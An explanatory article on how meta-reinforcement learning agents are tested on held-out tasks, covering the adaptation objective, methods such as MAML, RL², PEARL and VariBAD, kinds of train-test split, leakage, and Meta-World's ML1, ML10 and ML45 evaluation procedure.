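# Testing meta-reinforcement learning on held-out tasks: how tasks are split and what the mean success rate shows

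## What does it mean to test a meta-reinforcement learning agent on unseen tasks?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It usually learns one task at a time and needs a lot of experience to do so. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few attempts. To test this, researchers keep some tasks out of training and measure how well the agent performs on them. They often report the mean success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet the task's goal, averaged over the test tasks.

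### From one task to a distribution of tasks

A robot arm must move its gripper to a point above a table, but its sensor readings don't show where the point is. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 kinds of simulated manipulation task, uses this problem in its easiest test. At each time step the arm is in some state (where the gripper is, how far it is open). It takes an action, a small movement plus a force on the fingers, and receives a reward, a number that rises as the gripper nears the goal.

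The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt, which begins in a freshly drawn starting state and here runs for $L$ steps. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

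$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP.

In meta-RL, each task is a Markov decision process (MDP). If a robot arm has to reach a goal, moving the goal ten centimetres to the left changes the reward function and so creates a new task, even though the arm and its table are the same. The tasks come from a distribution $p(T)$, which in this example might be uniform over goal positions in a box above the table. In practice, the tasks usually share state and action spaces but differ in rewards, dynamics or starting states.

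The arm can learn to reach a single fixed goal with a policy based only on the current state. But no such policy can work for every task when the goal varies between tasks and is hidden from the arm. The arm has to move, observe how the reward changes, and use what it finds to choose its later actions. This use of experience within a task is called adaptation, and meta-RL tries to train it.

### The objective and its two loops

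Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe the thing to be learned as a function $f_\theta$. It takes in everything the agent has experienced so far in a task and gives out a policy. The numbers $\theta$, the meta-parameters, are what training adjusts. The agent spends a trial of $H$ consecutive episodes in the same task, and the first $K$ of them are free, in that their returns do not count. With the episodes numbered from 1, the objective is

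$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=K+1}^{H}G_k\;\Big|\;f_\theta,\,T\right]\right]$$

The inner expectation is the return that the agent collects on average on a single task, in the episodes that count. The outer expectation averages this over tasks. Together, $K$ and $H$ set the adaptation budget, which is the amount of experience the agent may gather on a new task before or while its returns count.

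The choice of $K$ also shapes what the agent learns to do. With a few free episodes, the arm can sweep the whole table, because a fruitless search doesn't lower its score. When $K=0$, every detour lowers the score, so the best strategy explores only as far as the gains within the trial make up for the loss.

Meta-reinforcement learning involves two learning processes that run at different speeds. The fast one, the inner loop, is the adaptation that $f_\theta$ carries out within a trial, over a handful of episodes. The slow one, the outer loop or meta-training, draws task after task from the training set, runs the inner loop on each, and changes $\theta$ so that the resulting policies earn more reward. Beck and colleagues point out that meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and that it fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, which may make that procedure worse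 on other tasks.

Nobody can compute the outer expectation exactly, so meta-training uses a sample of tasks. An agent can do well on that sample by memorising it, so held-out tasks provide a fresh sample for estimating the expectation.

### Three ways to adapt

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), introduced by Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, learns starting weights $\theta$ for a policy network that then adapts by gradient steps. On a new task, the agent runs some episodes with these weights, estimates which change to them would raise the return, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, giving $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta \hat J_T(\theta)$, where $\hat J_T$ is the estimated return in task $T$. The outer loop then runs new episodes with $\theta'$ and adjusts $\theta$ to improve the return after the step,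 so the starting weights need not perform well on any task before the step. Finn and colleagues tested this on a point that had to find a hidden goal in a square, using 20 episodes per gradient step in training. After one step on a new goal, the meta-trained weights did much better than weights conventionally pretrained on the same tasks.

*RL²* ("fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning"; Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) keeps the network's weights fixed at test time and adapts through memory. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. The network receives the latest state, action and reward, along with a signal that marks the end of an episode. Its internal state carries over between episodes of the same task and is reset before each new task. The network was trained on 1,000 small mazes with a hidden target,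 with two episodes per maze, and tested on 1,000 other mazes. In the best training run, successful episodes took an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, which is good evidence that the network used what it had seen. The success rate hardly changed, from 99.3% to 99.6%. Later methods replace the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

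The third approach treats the identity of the task as a hidden variable $z$ and infers it from experience. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEARL, in which a network turns the experience so far into a probability distribution over $z$. The agent draws one value from the distribution, acts for a whole episode as if that value were correct, and then updates the distribution. VariBAD (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) updates its distribution at every step and gives the policy the whole distribution, including its uncertainty. On a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal, the VariBAD agent searched the cells it had not yet ruled out, and from the third episode on it did as well as a policy that knew the goal. A strategy that guesses one goal per episode, as PEARL does, needed six episodes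 to do so.

These differences matter for testing because the methods need different adaptation budgets. Rakelly and colleagues scored PEARL only after two episodes of experience, and it outperformed MAML and RL² on simulated walking and running robots. Zintgraf and colleagues took their robot tasks from the same collection but looked at the first episode, in which only VariBAD and RL² adapted in time. PEARL began to do well from the third episode. The two papers differ in other details too, but PEARL is designed to act in its first episode without information about the task, so a test that counts that episode will put it at a disadvantage. A ranking of meta-RL methods therefore holds for a stated adaptation budget and may change under another.

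### One meta-test, step by step

After meta-training, $\theta$ stays fixed. The experimenter draws a held-out task, such as a goal position that the arm never had in training, and starts the agent with no experience of that task. MAML starts from its learned initial weights, RL² from an empty memory, and PEARL and VariBAD from their prior distribution over $z$.

The agent then interacts with the task and adapts for as many episodes as the budget allows. In the general scheme described in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), adaptation then stops and the agent is scored on further episodes. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the Meta-World benchmark, allows ten episodes of adaptation and then scores three episodes for each goal location. Adaptation and scoring are clearly separate for MAML, whose weights change only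 through gradient steps, but less clearly so for RL², whose memory keeps changing during the scored episodes.

The score can be the return or a yes-or-no measure of success. Yu and colleagues prefer success because the size of a reward does not directly indicate how well a policy performs the task. In their benchmark, an episode typically counts as a success if the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as five centimetres.

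Before the next task, the experimenter erases what the agent learned from the current one, whether it is stored in adapted weights, memory or an inferred $z$. Otherwise, the agent could carry information from one test task to the next, and its score would depend on the order of the tasks. The cycle repeats for every held-out task, and the result is the average score over tasks.

### How new is the new task?

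"Unseen" tasks can differ from the training tasks slightly or a great deal. An experimenter can also run the same procedure on the training tasks themselves, which shows whether meta-training worked at all. Some early benchmarks allowed little more than this. For example, when a simulated animal has to run either forwards or backwards, there are only two tasks, so an agent trained on both has no unseen task left to be tested on.

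A more demanding test uses new variations of a task family the agent has trained on. The arm has practised reaching for many points and now has to reach for another. This variation is parametric because a few numbers describe it completely, in this case the coordinates of the goal. Duan and colleagues' mazes test this, as do several of Rakelly and colleagues' robot tasks, which use 100 target speeds, directions or locations for training and 30 for testing. Good results show that the agent can identify a new task within a range it has already covered.

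The hardest unseen tasks come from a new family. For example, an agent trained to open drawers and press buttons might have to open a door for the first time. Yu and colleagues call such differences non-parametric, because no continuous change of a parameter turns a drawer into a door. They argue that an agent trained on variations of a single family is unlikely to succeed at such tasks, and they built Meta-World so that researchers could train agents on many families and test them on others.

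Success rates at these distances can differ widely. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with ten training families and five held-out ones, RL² reached 86.9% success on the training families and MAML reached 44.4%. On the held-out families, RL² reached 35.8% and MAML 31.6%. Each figure is the highest success rate reached, averaged over tasks and ten runs. RL²'s lead shrank from more than 42 percentage points to about four, so the training score would have been a poor guide to performance on new families.

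The objective above assumes that training and test tasks come from the same $p(T)$, which is also harder to satisfy with new families. For goal positions, a computer can draw both sets from the same box. For families, the assumption requires a distribution over kinds of task, such as "open a door" and "press a button", and nobody has written that distribution down. Yu and colleagues keep the single $p(T)$ as an assumption. McLean and colleagues write separate distributions for training and testing, which is the more cautious description. If the test families lie outside the training distribution, Hoppmann and Scholz call the test out-of-distribution, and a good average on the training tasks then doesn't guarantee success on the test tasks.

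### Two neighbouring kinds of test

Multi-task reinforcement learning also trains one agent on many tasks, often on the same benchmarks. The agent gets a label that identifies the task, and in Meta-World it can also see the goal, so it doesn't have to work out what the task is. There is no separate set of test tasks, and the agent's score is its average on the tasks it trained on. Yu and colleagues report 68.3% for the best multi-task method on ten families. This score is not directly comparable with the 35.8% of RL² on held-out families, because RL² was tested on new tasks without labels. A multi-task agent can't simply be tested on held-out families either, because its label is typically a list of zeros with a single one in the current task's position, and a family that was absent from training has no position in the list.

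Zero-shot generalisation also tests the agent on new tasks, but the agent gets no experience of them before scoring starts, and its policy does not change in response to what happens. This can work when the observations reveal the task. An arm that sees its goal can reach for a new position at the first attempt, because one policy covers all positions. If the goal is hidden, a zero-shot agent can only act on which goals are likely. Zintgraf and colleagues also score from the first episode, with no unscored episodes beforehand ($K=0$), but this differs from zero-shot generalisation because VariBAD and RL² adapt to the unknown task during that episode.

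## How are the training and test tasks chosen?

Researchers separate training tasks from test tasks in four main ways. They draw both at random from one range of a parameter such as speed, reserve part of that range for testing, reserve whole task families for testing, or split the tasks generated by a program. The same success rate supports a different conclusion in each case, because the methods differ in how similar the test tasks are to the training tasks.

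### Random draws from one family

Many of these tests use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In HalfCheetahVel, a two-legged runner has to match a target speed that it must infer from its rewards. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) draws the target uniformly between 0 and 2. *HarmoDT* (2024), a paper on learning many tasks from recorded data, spreads 40 targets uniformly between 0 and 3 metres per second, with 35 for training and 5 for testing.

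If the 40 target speeds are evenly spaced, neighbouring targets are about 0.08 m/s apart. *Task-Aware Harmony Multi-Task Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists tasks 2, 7, 15, 23 and 26 for testing and the other 35 for training. If the tasks are numbered in order of speed, every test speed has a training speed just above and just below it. For example, task 15 would have a target of 1.15 m/s, and the agent would have trained on 1.08 and 1.23 m/s.

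Drawing the speeds at random also mostly tests interpolation, where the agent has to handle a speed between two it trained on. With 35 training speeds, a new speed from the same distribution falls outside their range only if it is the lowest or highest of all 36. By symmetry, the probability of this is 2/36, or about 6%.

Success on such a split shows that the agent can work out a hidden speed from its rewards and run at roughly that speed, but not that it can do anything it hasn't practised. In the evenly spaced example, an agent that picked the closest speed from its training would miss the target by only 0.08 m/s.

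AntDir tasks differ in direction instead of speed. In the *HarmoDT* version, a four-legged robot must run in one of 50 directions in the plane, 5 of which are held out. The 45 training directions are 8 degrees apart on average, and because the directions form a circle, every held-out direction lies between two training directions.

Maze tests can be easier than they look. Najar and colleagues use PointMaze, in which an agent in a 7×7 maze is rewarded only for reaching a hidden goal at least ten steps from its start. They train on 100 combinations of start and goal and test on 24 others. A maze of this size has at most 49 cells, so some of the 100 training tasks must share a goal cell, and a test task may combine a goal from training with a new start. Success shows that the agent can search this maze efficiently and remember where it has looked. Showing that it can find its way around an unfamiliar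 maze would require holding out whole layouts, as Duan and colleagues did with their 1,000 test mazes.

HalfCheetahDir has only two tasks, one for each direction, and neither is held out for testing. Holding one out would not help, because an agent trained only on the other would have no reason to learn to adapt. *MetaDiffuser* (2023) holds out 10 of 40 tasks in its other environments but trains and tests on the same two tasks in HalfCheetahDir. A good score shows that the agent can tell two practised tasks apart and switch to the right behaviour. This is a useful check that the agent adapts, but it gives no evidence about new tasks. The test was still in use in 2025, when You and Kurniawati included it with AntDir and HalfCheetahVel in what they described as standard evaluation in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*.

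### Gaps in the range and values beyond it

An experimenter can make a parametric test harder by holding out part of the parameter range, so that the agent has to extrapolate beyond the values it trained on. *Towards Effective Context for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a runner on target speeds from 0 to 2.5 and tests it on speeds from 2.5 to 3.0. It splits body mass the same way.

Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an agent can fail on a task outside the training range even when it recognises the task correctly. In the agents they study, an encoder turns experience into a vector that describes the task, and a policy chooses actions based on that vector. During training, the policy only receives vectors for tasks within the range. A task outside the range produces a kind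 of vector the policy has never received, and a more accurate encoder doesn't fix that. Their method pushes some training vectors outwards, simulates short episodes there with a learned model, and trains the policy on these episodes, with less weight where the model is uncertain. It had the highest average return on out-of-range tasks in all eight MuJoCo families they tried, compared with five other methods. They also state that transfer to qualitatively different families is outside the scope of their work, and the same limit applies to any test of this type.

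*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025), which introduces a method called TAVT, gives the most direct comparison of the two kinds of split. It uses two Meta-World task families, reaching for a point and pushing an object to a point, and marks off an inner region within the space of goals. In the first version, training and test goals both come from the whole space. In the second, the agent trains on the outer region and is tested on the inner one, so it has to interpolate across a gap. The third swaps the regions, so the agent has to extrapolate. The table gives mean success rates in per cent over five runs.

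| Method | Push, same space | Push, interpolation | Push, extrapolation | Reach, same space | Reach, interpolation | Reach, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 94 | 78 | 55 | 97 | 56 | 48 |
| RL² | 98 | 79 | 38 | 95 | 86 | 73 |
| VariBAD | 88 | 83 | 65 | 73 | 82 | 82 |
| PEARL | 61 | 79 | 55 | 48 | 52 | 48 |
| TAVT | 98 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 96 | 99 |

RL² nearly always succeeds at pushing when the goals come from the same space, but in only 38% of attempts when it has to extrapolate. MAML and RL² get worse from left to right on each family. VariBAD and PEARL don't follow this order throughout, though many of the standard deviations across runs are above ten points, so the smaller differences mean little. The columns also differ in more than the kind of split, because swapping the regions changes both the training and the test goals, and some goals may be harder to reach.

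*Task-Aware Virtual Training* describes both altered splits as out-of-distribution because no test goal lies in the training region. Test tasks with this label vary a good deal, and their distance from the nearest training task can matter as much as whether they require interpolation or extrapolation. In the paper's speed test, which requires interpolation, the agent trains on speeds from 0 to 0.5 and from 3.0 to 3.5 and has to run at speeds such as 1.75, which is 1.25 away from the closest trained speed. In the 2020 test with speeds from 2.5 to 3.0, which requires extrapolation, no target is more than 0.5 beyond the trained range.

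*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trains a four-legged robot on directions in the lower part of the range from 0 to 360 degrees and tests it on directions in the higher part. Because 359 degrees is next to 0, some of the test directions near the top of the range are close to training directions. The paper's split of speeds, with low speeds for training and high ones for testing, does not have this problem.

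Success beyond the trained range is better evidence of a general skill than success within it, but this evidence covers only the parameter that was varied, and only as far beyond the range as the test went. An agent that can run slightly faster than it did in training may fail at twice the speed, which might require a different gait.

### Families held out by hand

Interpolation and extrapolation both require a scale on which to place the tasks. Task families have no such scale, so a researcher who wants to test on new families has to choose which ones to hold out. Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 each hold out five families for testing.

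A high score on held-out task families supports a stronger claim than a high score on new speeds, because it suggests that what the agent learned on some kinds of task helps it with other kinds. The claim is weaker if the held-out families closely resemble the training families. For example, closing a door is less new to an agent that has practised opening one than to an agent that has only pressed buttons. There is no agreed measure of this resemblance, so readers have to compare the lists of training and test tasks themselves.

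Najar and colleagues' agent, which uses a small neural network as memory and updates it while acting, succeeds in more than half of its attempts on the held-out families of ML10 and ML45. When they plotted the agent's internal representations of the ML10 tasks, the held-out tasks lined up with related training tasks. They take this as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation. The alignment also fits a more modest explanation, that the agent treats a new family as a variant of one it knows and succeeds when the two are similar enough. The overall success rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Reporting the score for each held-out family alongside the most similar training family would help.

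### Tasks from a generator

Designing task families by hand is slow, and training on many of them takes a lot of compute. *XLand-100B* (2024) observes that much of meta-RL research has therefore used either very simple task distributions or very small sets of hard tasks. A program that generates tasks can instead supply any number of them for both training and testing.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) generates tasks on a grid from rules and goals. A rule changes the world when a condition holds. For example, a blue pyramid and a purple square turn into a red circle when the agent puts them on neighbouring tiles. A goal only checks a condition, such as whether a red circle is next to a green circle.

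The generator works backwards from a randomly chosen goal. It picks rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need, and so on, which gives a tree with the goal at its root. At the start of an episode, the grid contains only the objects at the ends of the branches, in random positions, and the agent has to trigger the rules in the right order. The generator also adds distractor rules, which use up needed objects without producing anything useful. In the example, putting the purple square next to a yellow circle makes the goal unreachable until the next episode. The agent can see part of the grid but is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment and remember the results.

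The library has 70 possible objects, made from ten colours and seven shapes, along with 14 kinds of goal and 11 kinds of rule. Nikulin and colleagues used these parts to make four collections of increasing variety, each with one million distinct sets of rules and goals. They also made versions of two of these collections with three million sets each. Their example code shuffles a collection and puts 80% into training, which leaves 200,000 tasks out of a million for testing.

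After such a random split, every test task is a new combination, but the agent has almost certainly seen its parts in training. A good score would show that the agent can discover and use new combinations of known parts. This is a wider skill than matching a new speed, but it is still within the training distribution. For a harder test, Nikulin and colleagues removed some kinds of goal from training, kept all the kinds of rule, and evaluated an RL² agent on 4,096 tasks with the missing goals. A large gap remained between training and test performance, even in the simplest collection. Because a generator can provide an easy split or a hard one, readers can't tell which was used from the benchmark's name alone. *ARM-FM* (2025), for instance, reports results on the first 1,000 tasks of a medium-difficulty collection. This choice fixes the test tasks but does not by itself keep them out of training.

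*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trains agents on generated tasks and tests them on tasks made by people. Each task is a level in a two-dimensional physics simulator, built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent must always make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from any red ones. The generator adds shapes one by one, ensures that the agent has at least one motor or thruster to control, and discards levels that are solved even when the agent does nothing. The 74 hand-made test levels include a walking robot, a pinball table and a car that must jump a gap.

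The agent trained for five billion steps on generated levels and never on the hand-made ones. It learned to solve most of the small hand-made levels and some of the medium ones, and made slow, uneven progress on the large ones. This is good evidence that practice on random physics puzzles transfers to puzzles that people find meaningful. The test doesn't show adaptation in the meta-RL sense, because the agent sees every object in the level and has no hidden task to discover. Matthews and colleagues describe the test as zero-shot.

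Matthews and colleagues measured further learning separately, by continuing to train the agent on individual test levels. On the level with the car, an agent trained from scratch never reached the target in a billion steps. The pretrained agent succeeded about 5% of the time without any practice on the level and became reliable after a little practice. They stress that cases like this, where the pretrained agent learns a level that an agent trained from scratch cannot, are rare and occurred on only 2 of the 74 levels.

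### The assumed distribution and the actual one

The assumption that training and test tasks share one distribution $p(T)$ is what allows a test score to stand for tasks outside the test. Let $S(T)$ be the agent's expected score on task $T$. If $n$ test tasks are independent draws from $p(T)$, their average score satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(T_i)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\left[S(T)\right]$$

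If researchers draw the test tasks at random from the task distribution, the average score on them is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole distribution. Random sampling is easy when tasks differ only in target speed, but researchers still have to choose the range of speeds. HalfCheetahVel results in two papers may come from different ranges, such as 0 to 2 and 0 to 3, in which case their averages estimate different quantities.

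The equation doesn't apply to families chosen by hand, because they weren't drawn from a distribution, so the average score describes only those families. A reader may still expect similar results on other families because they resemble the tested ones, but sampling theory doesn't justify that expectation. A benchmark's designers could treat their list of families as the whole population and pick the held-out ones at random. The average would then estimate performance across that list, though still not across robot manipulation in general.

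A paper can be inconsistent about whether training and test tasks come from a single distribution $p(T)$. Najar and colleagues define test tasks as draws from the training distribution, but their algorithms sample from two distributions, and they describe ML10 and ML45 as tests on out-of-distribution task families.

A task generator defines $p(T)$ explicitly, but the training and test distributions can still differ. Matthews and colleagues point out that the hand-made levels in Kinetix lie within the support of the training distribution, so the generator could in principle produce them. It might do so extremely rarely, since attaching random shapes to one another is unlikely to produce a working walker. Their training procedure also moves away from the generator's distribution. It estimates the agent's success rate $p$ on many random levels and prioritizes those with a high value of $p(1-p)$,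 which is greatest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero for levels that it always or never solves.

Theorists have begun to drop the assumption that training and test tasks come from a single distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds on the error when the two distributions differ. To apply such a bound to hand-picked task families, one would still have to specify both distributions.

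### Leakage

In machine learning, leakage means that information about the test gets into training, or that a model can pass the test in an easier way than intended. A split that appears to keep the training and test tasks separate can still leak in three ways.

Some test tasks count as new but barely differ from training tasks, such as a target speed of 1.15 m/s when the training speeds include 1.08 and 1.23 m/s. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) calls the HalfCheetah benchmarks simplistic for a related reason, because with two directions or a small range of speeds, the best policies for different tasks are similar. Generated tasks can have the same problem. Nikulin and colleagues filtered out repeated tasks, but two distinct tasks can still differ only in the colour of one object. For speeds and goal positions, reporting the distance from each test task to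 its closest training task would expose the problem. For generated tasks, holding out a kind of goal or rule is a better safeguard than a random split.

The observation can also reveal the task, and a high score is then weak evidence of adaptation. Najar and colleagues switched off their agent's memory updates within episodes but let it keep its summaries of earlier episodes. Its test performance fell sharply on PointMaze, where the goal is hidden, but hardly changed on ML10. They explain that ML10 shows the agent the goal position, so it mainly has to identify the task family, and that families are easy to tell apart once learned. Visible goals are a legitimate design choice, since a robot at work will often know where its goal is, but they change what the test measures. Nikulin and colleagues hid the rules and goals from their agents so that the agents had to discover them through exploration.

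Researchers can also bias the results by using the test tasks to choose a method, even if the agent never trains on those tasks. Suppose they try ten equally good versions of a method, measure the success rate of each on the test tasks, and publish the best score. If chance moves each score up or down by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the published score will on average be about 8 points too high.

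The standard protection is a third set, the validation tasks. Researchers make all such choices on these tasks, then run the test once. If a generator supplies 200,000 held-out tasks, they can set aside a few thousand for validation and still have plenty for the test. But a benchmark with only five held-out families has none to spare, so researchers would have to take validation families from the training set, which leaves the agent with less to learn from.

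## How does Meta-World split its tasks and run a test?

ML10 and ML45 each hold out only five task families, so the results depend heavily on which families those are and on what the agent is allowed to do in them before scoring starts.

### One robot arm and fifty task families

Meta-World simulates a Sawyer, a single-armed robot, at a table with everyday objects. The 50 task families include opening doors, pressing buttons, turning faucets and inserting pegs. Yu and colleagues define a task by its reward function, the object's starting position and the target position. The reward function determines the family, and the two positions determine the variation.

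One network has to control the arm in every family, so actions and observations have the same format throughout. An action consists of four numbers between −1 and 1. Three of them move the gripper through space and the fourth controls its fingers, so the agent doesn't steer the arm's joints itself. An observation consists of 39 numbers, and McLean and colleagues give their layout:

| Content | Numbers |
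|---|---|
| Position of the gripper | 3 |
| How far the gripper is open | 1 |
| Position and orientation of the first object | 7 |
| Position and orientation of the second object | 7 |
| The same 18 measurements at the previous time step | 18 |
| Position of the goal | 3 |

In families with a single object, the second object's seven numbers are zero. In the meta-learning tests, the three goal numbers are also zero, which hides the goal from the agent, although some published experiments on ML10 left the goal visible.

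None of the 39 numbers identifies the object. The same seven numbers give the position and orientation of a door in one task and of a drawer in another, and the agent gets neither a camera image nor a task label. It has to infer the object and the task from the values, how they change when it acts, and the rewards.

Yu and colleagues also gave the reward functions a common structure. The reward for picking up and placing an object combines parts for reaching, grasping and placing, and simpler families use only some of these. In the 2021 revision of the benchmark, all rewards lie between 0 and 10, and 10 always means that the agent has solved the task. If some families had much larger rewards than others, a learning algorithm might learn mostly from those and fail to learn what the families have in common.

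Each family also had to be learnable on its own, because otherwise a failure on a held-out family would be weak evidence about meta-learning. McLean and colleagues report that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reaches a success rate of roughly 90% in at least 45 of the 50 families after 20 million time steps.

### Why the positions vary

Within each family, Meta-World places objects and goals at random. Yu and colleagues added this variation to prevent agents from memorising a fixed sequence of movements for each family. If doors always stood in one place and drawers in another, an agent could recognise the family from the object's coordinates and repeat the movements that worked before. It would do well in training without learning anything it could use on a new family. When both objects can appear in many places, coordinates are a much less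 reliable clue.

Yu and colleagues also expect the variation to make families overlap. For some starting and goal positions, closing a drawer looks almost the same as pushing a block. They argue that such overlaps make a network more likely to share what it learns between families instead of storing a separate solution for each.

Random positions don't remove every clue to the task family. At the first time step, the zeros in the second object's places distinguish families with one object from families with two, so an agent can narrow down the family before it moves. This information is legitimate, since a real robot could also count the objects in front of it.

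The positions that vary also differ between families, according to *Task Descriptions* from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the benchmark's software. The puck and its goal both vary in position in the push family, while only the lever does in the lever family. With the goal hidden, an agent in the push family has to discover by trial and error where the puck should go. An agent in the lever family can see where the lever is, so once it knows that it has to pull the lever down by 90 degrees, it has little left to learn. A single average over families therefore combines tests of somewhat different abilities.

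According to the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, the software samples the tasks for a run when the experimenter sets up the benchmark, and a fixed seed makes the sample repeatable. Runs with different seeds can therefore have different positions but always have the same families. Repeating the experiment with new seeds shows how much the result depends on the positions, but not how much it depends on the choice of families.

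### ML1, ML10 and ML45

In ML1, the agent trains and is tested on a single task family. Yu and colleagues trained it on 50 random combinations of object and goal positions and tested it on 50 others. They ran this test on three families (reaching, pushing, and picking up and placing an object), but the software accepts any of Meta-World's 50. The variation is parametric, so ML1 resembles the tests that vary running speed or direction.

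ML10 and ML45 test the agent on whole families that it never met in training, and at positions that are also new.

| Test | Training families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| ML10 | basketball, button-press-topdown, door-open, drawer-close, peg-insert-side, pick-place, push, reach, sweep, window-open | door-close, drawer-open, lever-pull, shelf-place, sweep-into |
| ML45 | all 15 families of ML10 and 30 others | bin-picking, box-close, door-lock, door-unlock, hand-insert |

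The five families that ML10 holds out are all training families in ML45. An agent trained for ML45 therefore can't take the ML10 test, because it has already trained on the test families. The overlap also means that ML10 and ML45 scores differ both because ML45 has more training families and because its test families are different, and may be easier or harder.

McLean and colleagues observe that current methods struggle less with new positions in one family (ML1) than with new families (ML10), and they recommend that future benchmarks fill the large gap between the two. Their version of the software adds ML25, a ready-made set of intermediate size, and lets researchers choose their own training and test sets. Researchers could then hold out different families in turn, which the fixed lists of ML10 and ML45 don't allow.

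The documentation for these tests gives conflicting numbers. The *Basic Usage* guide lists three held-out families for ML10, but the original paper and the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* both list five. For ML1, the *Benchmark Descriptions* list 10 held-out positions, the paper lists 50, and the current evaluation procedure uses 40. ML10 clearly has five held-out families, but the number of positions for ML1 is unclear, so a paper that reports a score should state how many it used.

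A software bug can also break the split. In *Fix ML environment registration bugs and improve meta-learning entry points*, a proposed change to Meta-World's code, the user marcusfechner reports that the command for creating ML1's training tasks silently loaded the test tasks instead, because the names for both sets pointed to the test set. An agent trained this way would practise on the same positions used to test it, so its score wouldn't show how well it handles new positions. The report doesn't identify any published result that the error affected. Researchers can guard against such errors by comparing the two lists of positions before training.

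### How similar are the held-out families to the training families?

Yu and colleagues state that they intentionally chose training tasks that are structurally similar to the test tasks. For ML10, they could pick ten suitable families from the 45 left after they chose the test families. ML45 trains on every family outside the test set, so they could ensure similarity only by holding out families that resemble some of the training families.

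Judging by their names and descriptions, four of the five families that ML10 holds out have an obvious relative in training:

| Held-out family | Closest training family | What they share | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| door-close | door-open | a door on a hinge | the door starts open and has to move the other way |
| drawer-open | drawer-close | a sliding drawer | the drawer starts closed and has to move the other way |
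| sweep-into | sweep | sweeping a puck across the table | the puck has to go into a hole instead of off the table |
| shelf-place | pick-place | picking up an object and placing it | the object has to end up on a shelf |
| lever-pull | none obvious | | a lever that has to turn by 90 degrees |

The matches in ML45 are looser. Locking and unlocking a door involve turning something, as do the training families of opening and closing a faucet. Bin-picking, where the arm moves an object from one bin to another, resembles pick-place. Box-close involves putting a lid on a box, which is similar to putting a nut on a peg in assembly. Hand-insert, where the gripper goes into a hole, is related to reaching. Locking and unlocking also resemble each other, so an agent that can do one may well manage the other. In that case, the five test families provide fewer than five separate pieces of evidence.

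Having a similar family in the training set doesn't necessarily make a held-out family easy. Opening and closing a door require opposite movements, so an agent that recognised the door and repeated what it had practised would push or pull the wrong way. Paired families can also differ in difficulty. McLean and colleagues list door-close and drawer-close among the families that only require the arm to apply force to an object, and drawer-open among those that also require grasping. By that description, an agent in ML10 that has practised closing drawers still has to learn to grasp the handle before it can open one, though it can practise grasping in other training families such as pick-place.

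Choosing similar families is defensible because, as Yu and colleagues point out, experience on one task can speed up learning on another only if the two share some structure. But the choice makes a high score weaker evidence about performance on families unlike any in training. It also makes a low score more informative than it would be with families chosen at random, because the agent failed even though the designers had picked training tasks that should help.

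### From ten practice episodes to one score

The Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* guide gives more detail on the Meta-World+ procedure, in which the agent adapts for ten episodes and is then scored on three more. For ML10, the test might start with one held-out position in the door-close family. The agent runs all thirteen episodes there, and the experimenter then resets the agent before moving to the next position.

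The procedure works for methods that adapt at every time step, such as RL², and for methods that adapt after a batch of episodes, such as MAML. The Farama Foundation recommends that the agent act deterministically in the scored episodes, so any random exploration has to happen during the adaptation episodes.

Each of the five held-out families has 40 goal positions. The number of episodes behind one score on ML10 or ML45 is therefore

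$$5\times 40\times 3=600 \text{ scored episodes, after } 5\times 40\times 10=2{,}000 \text{ adaptation episodes.}$$

Each of the five families contributes 120 scored episodes, a fifth of the total. The mean success rate is the share of all 600 that succeed. With ten seeds, as McLean and colleagues use, the totals rise to 6,000 scored and 20,000 adaptation episodes, but all come from the same five families. ML1 has only one family, so its score is based on 120 scored and 400 adaptation episodes if it uses 40 positions.

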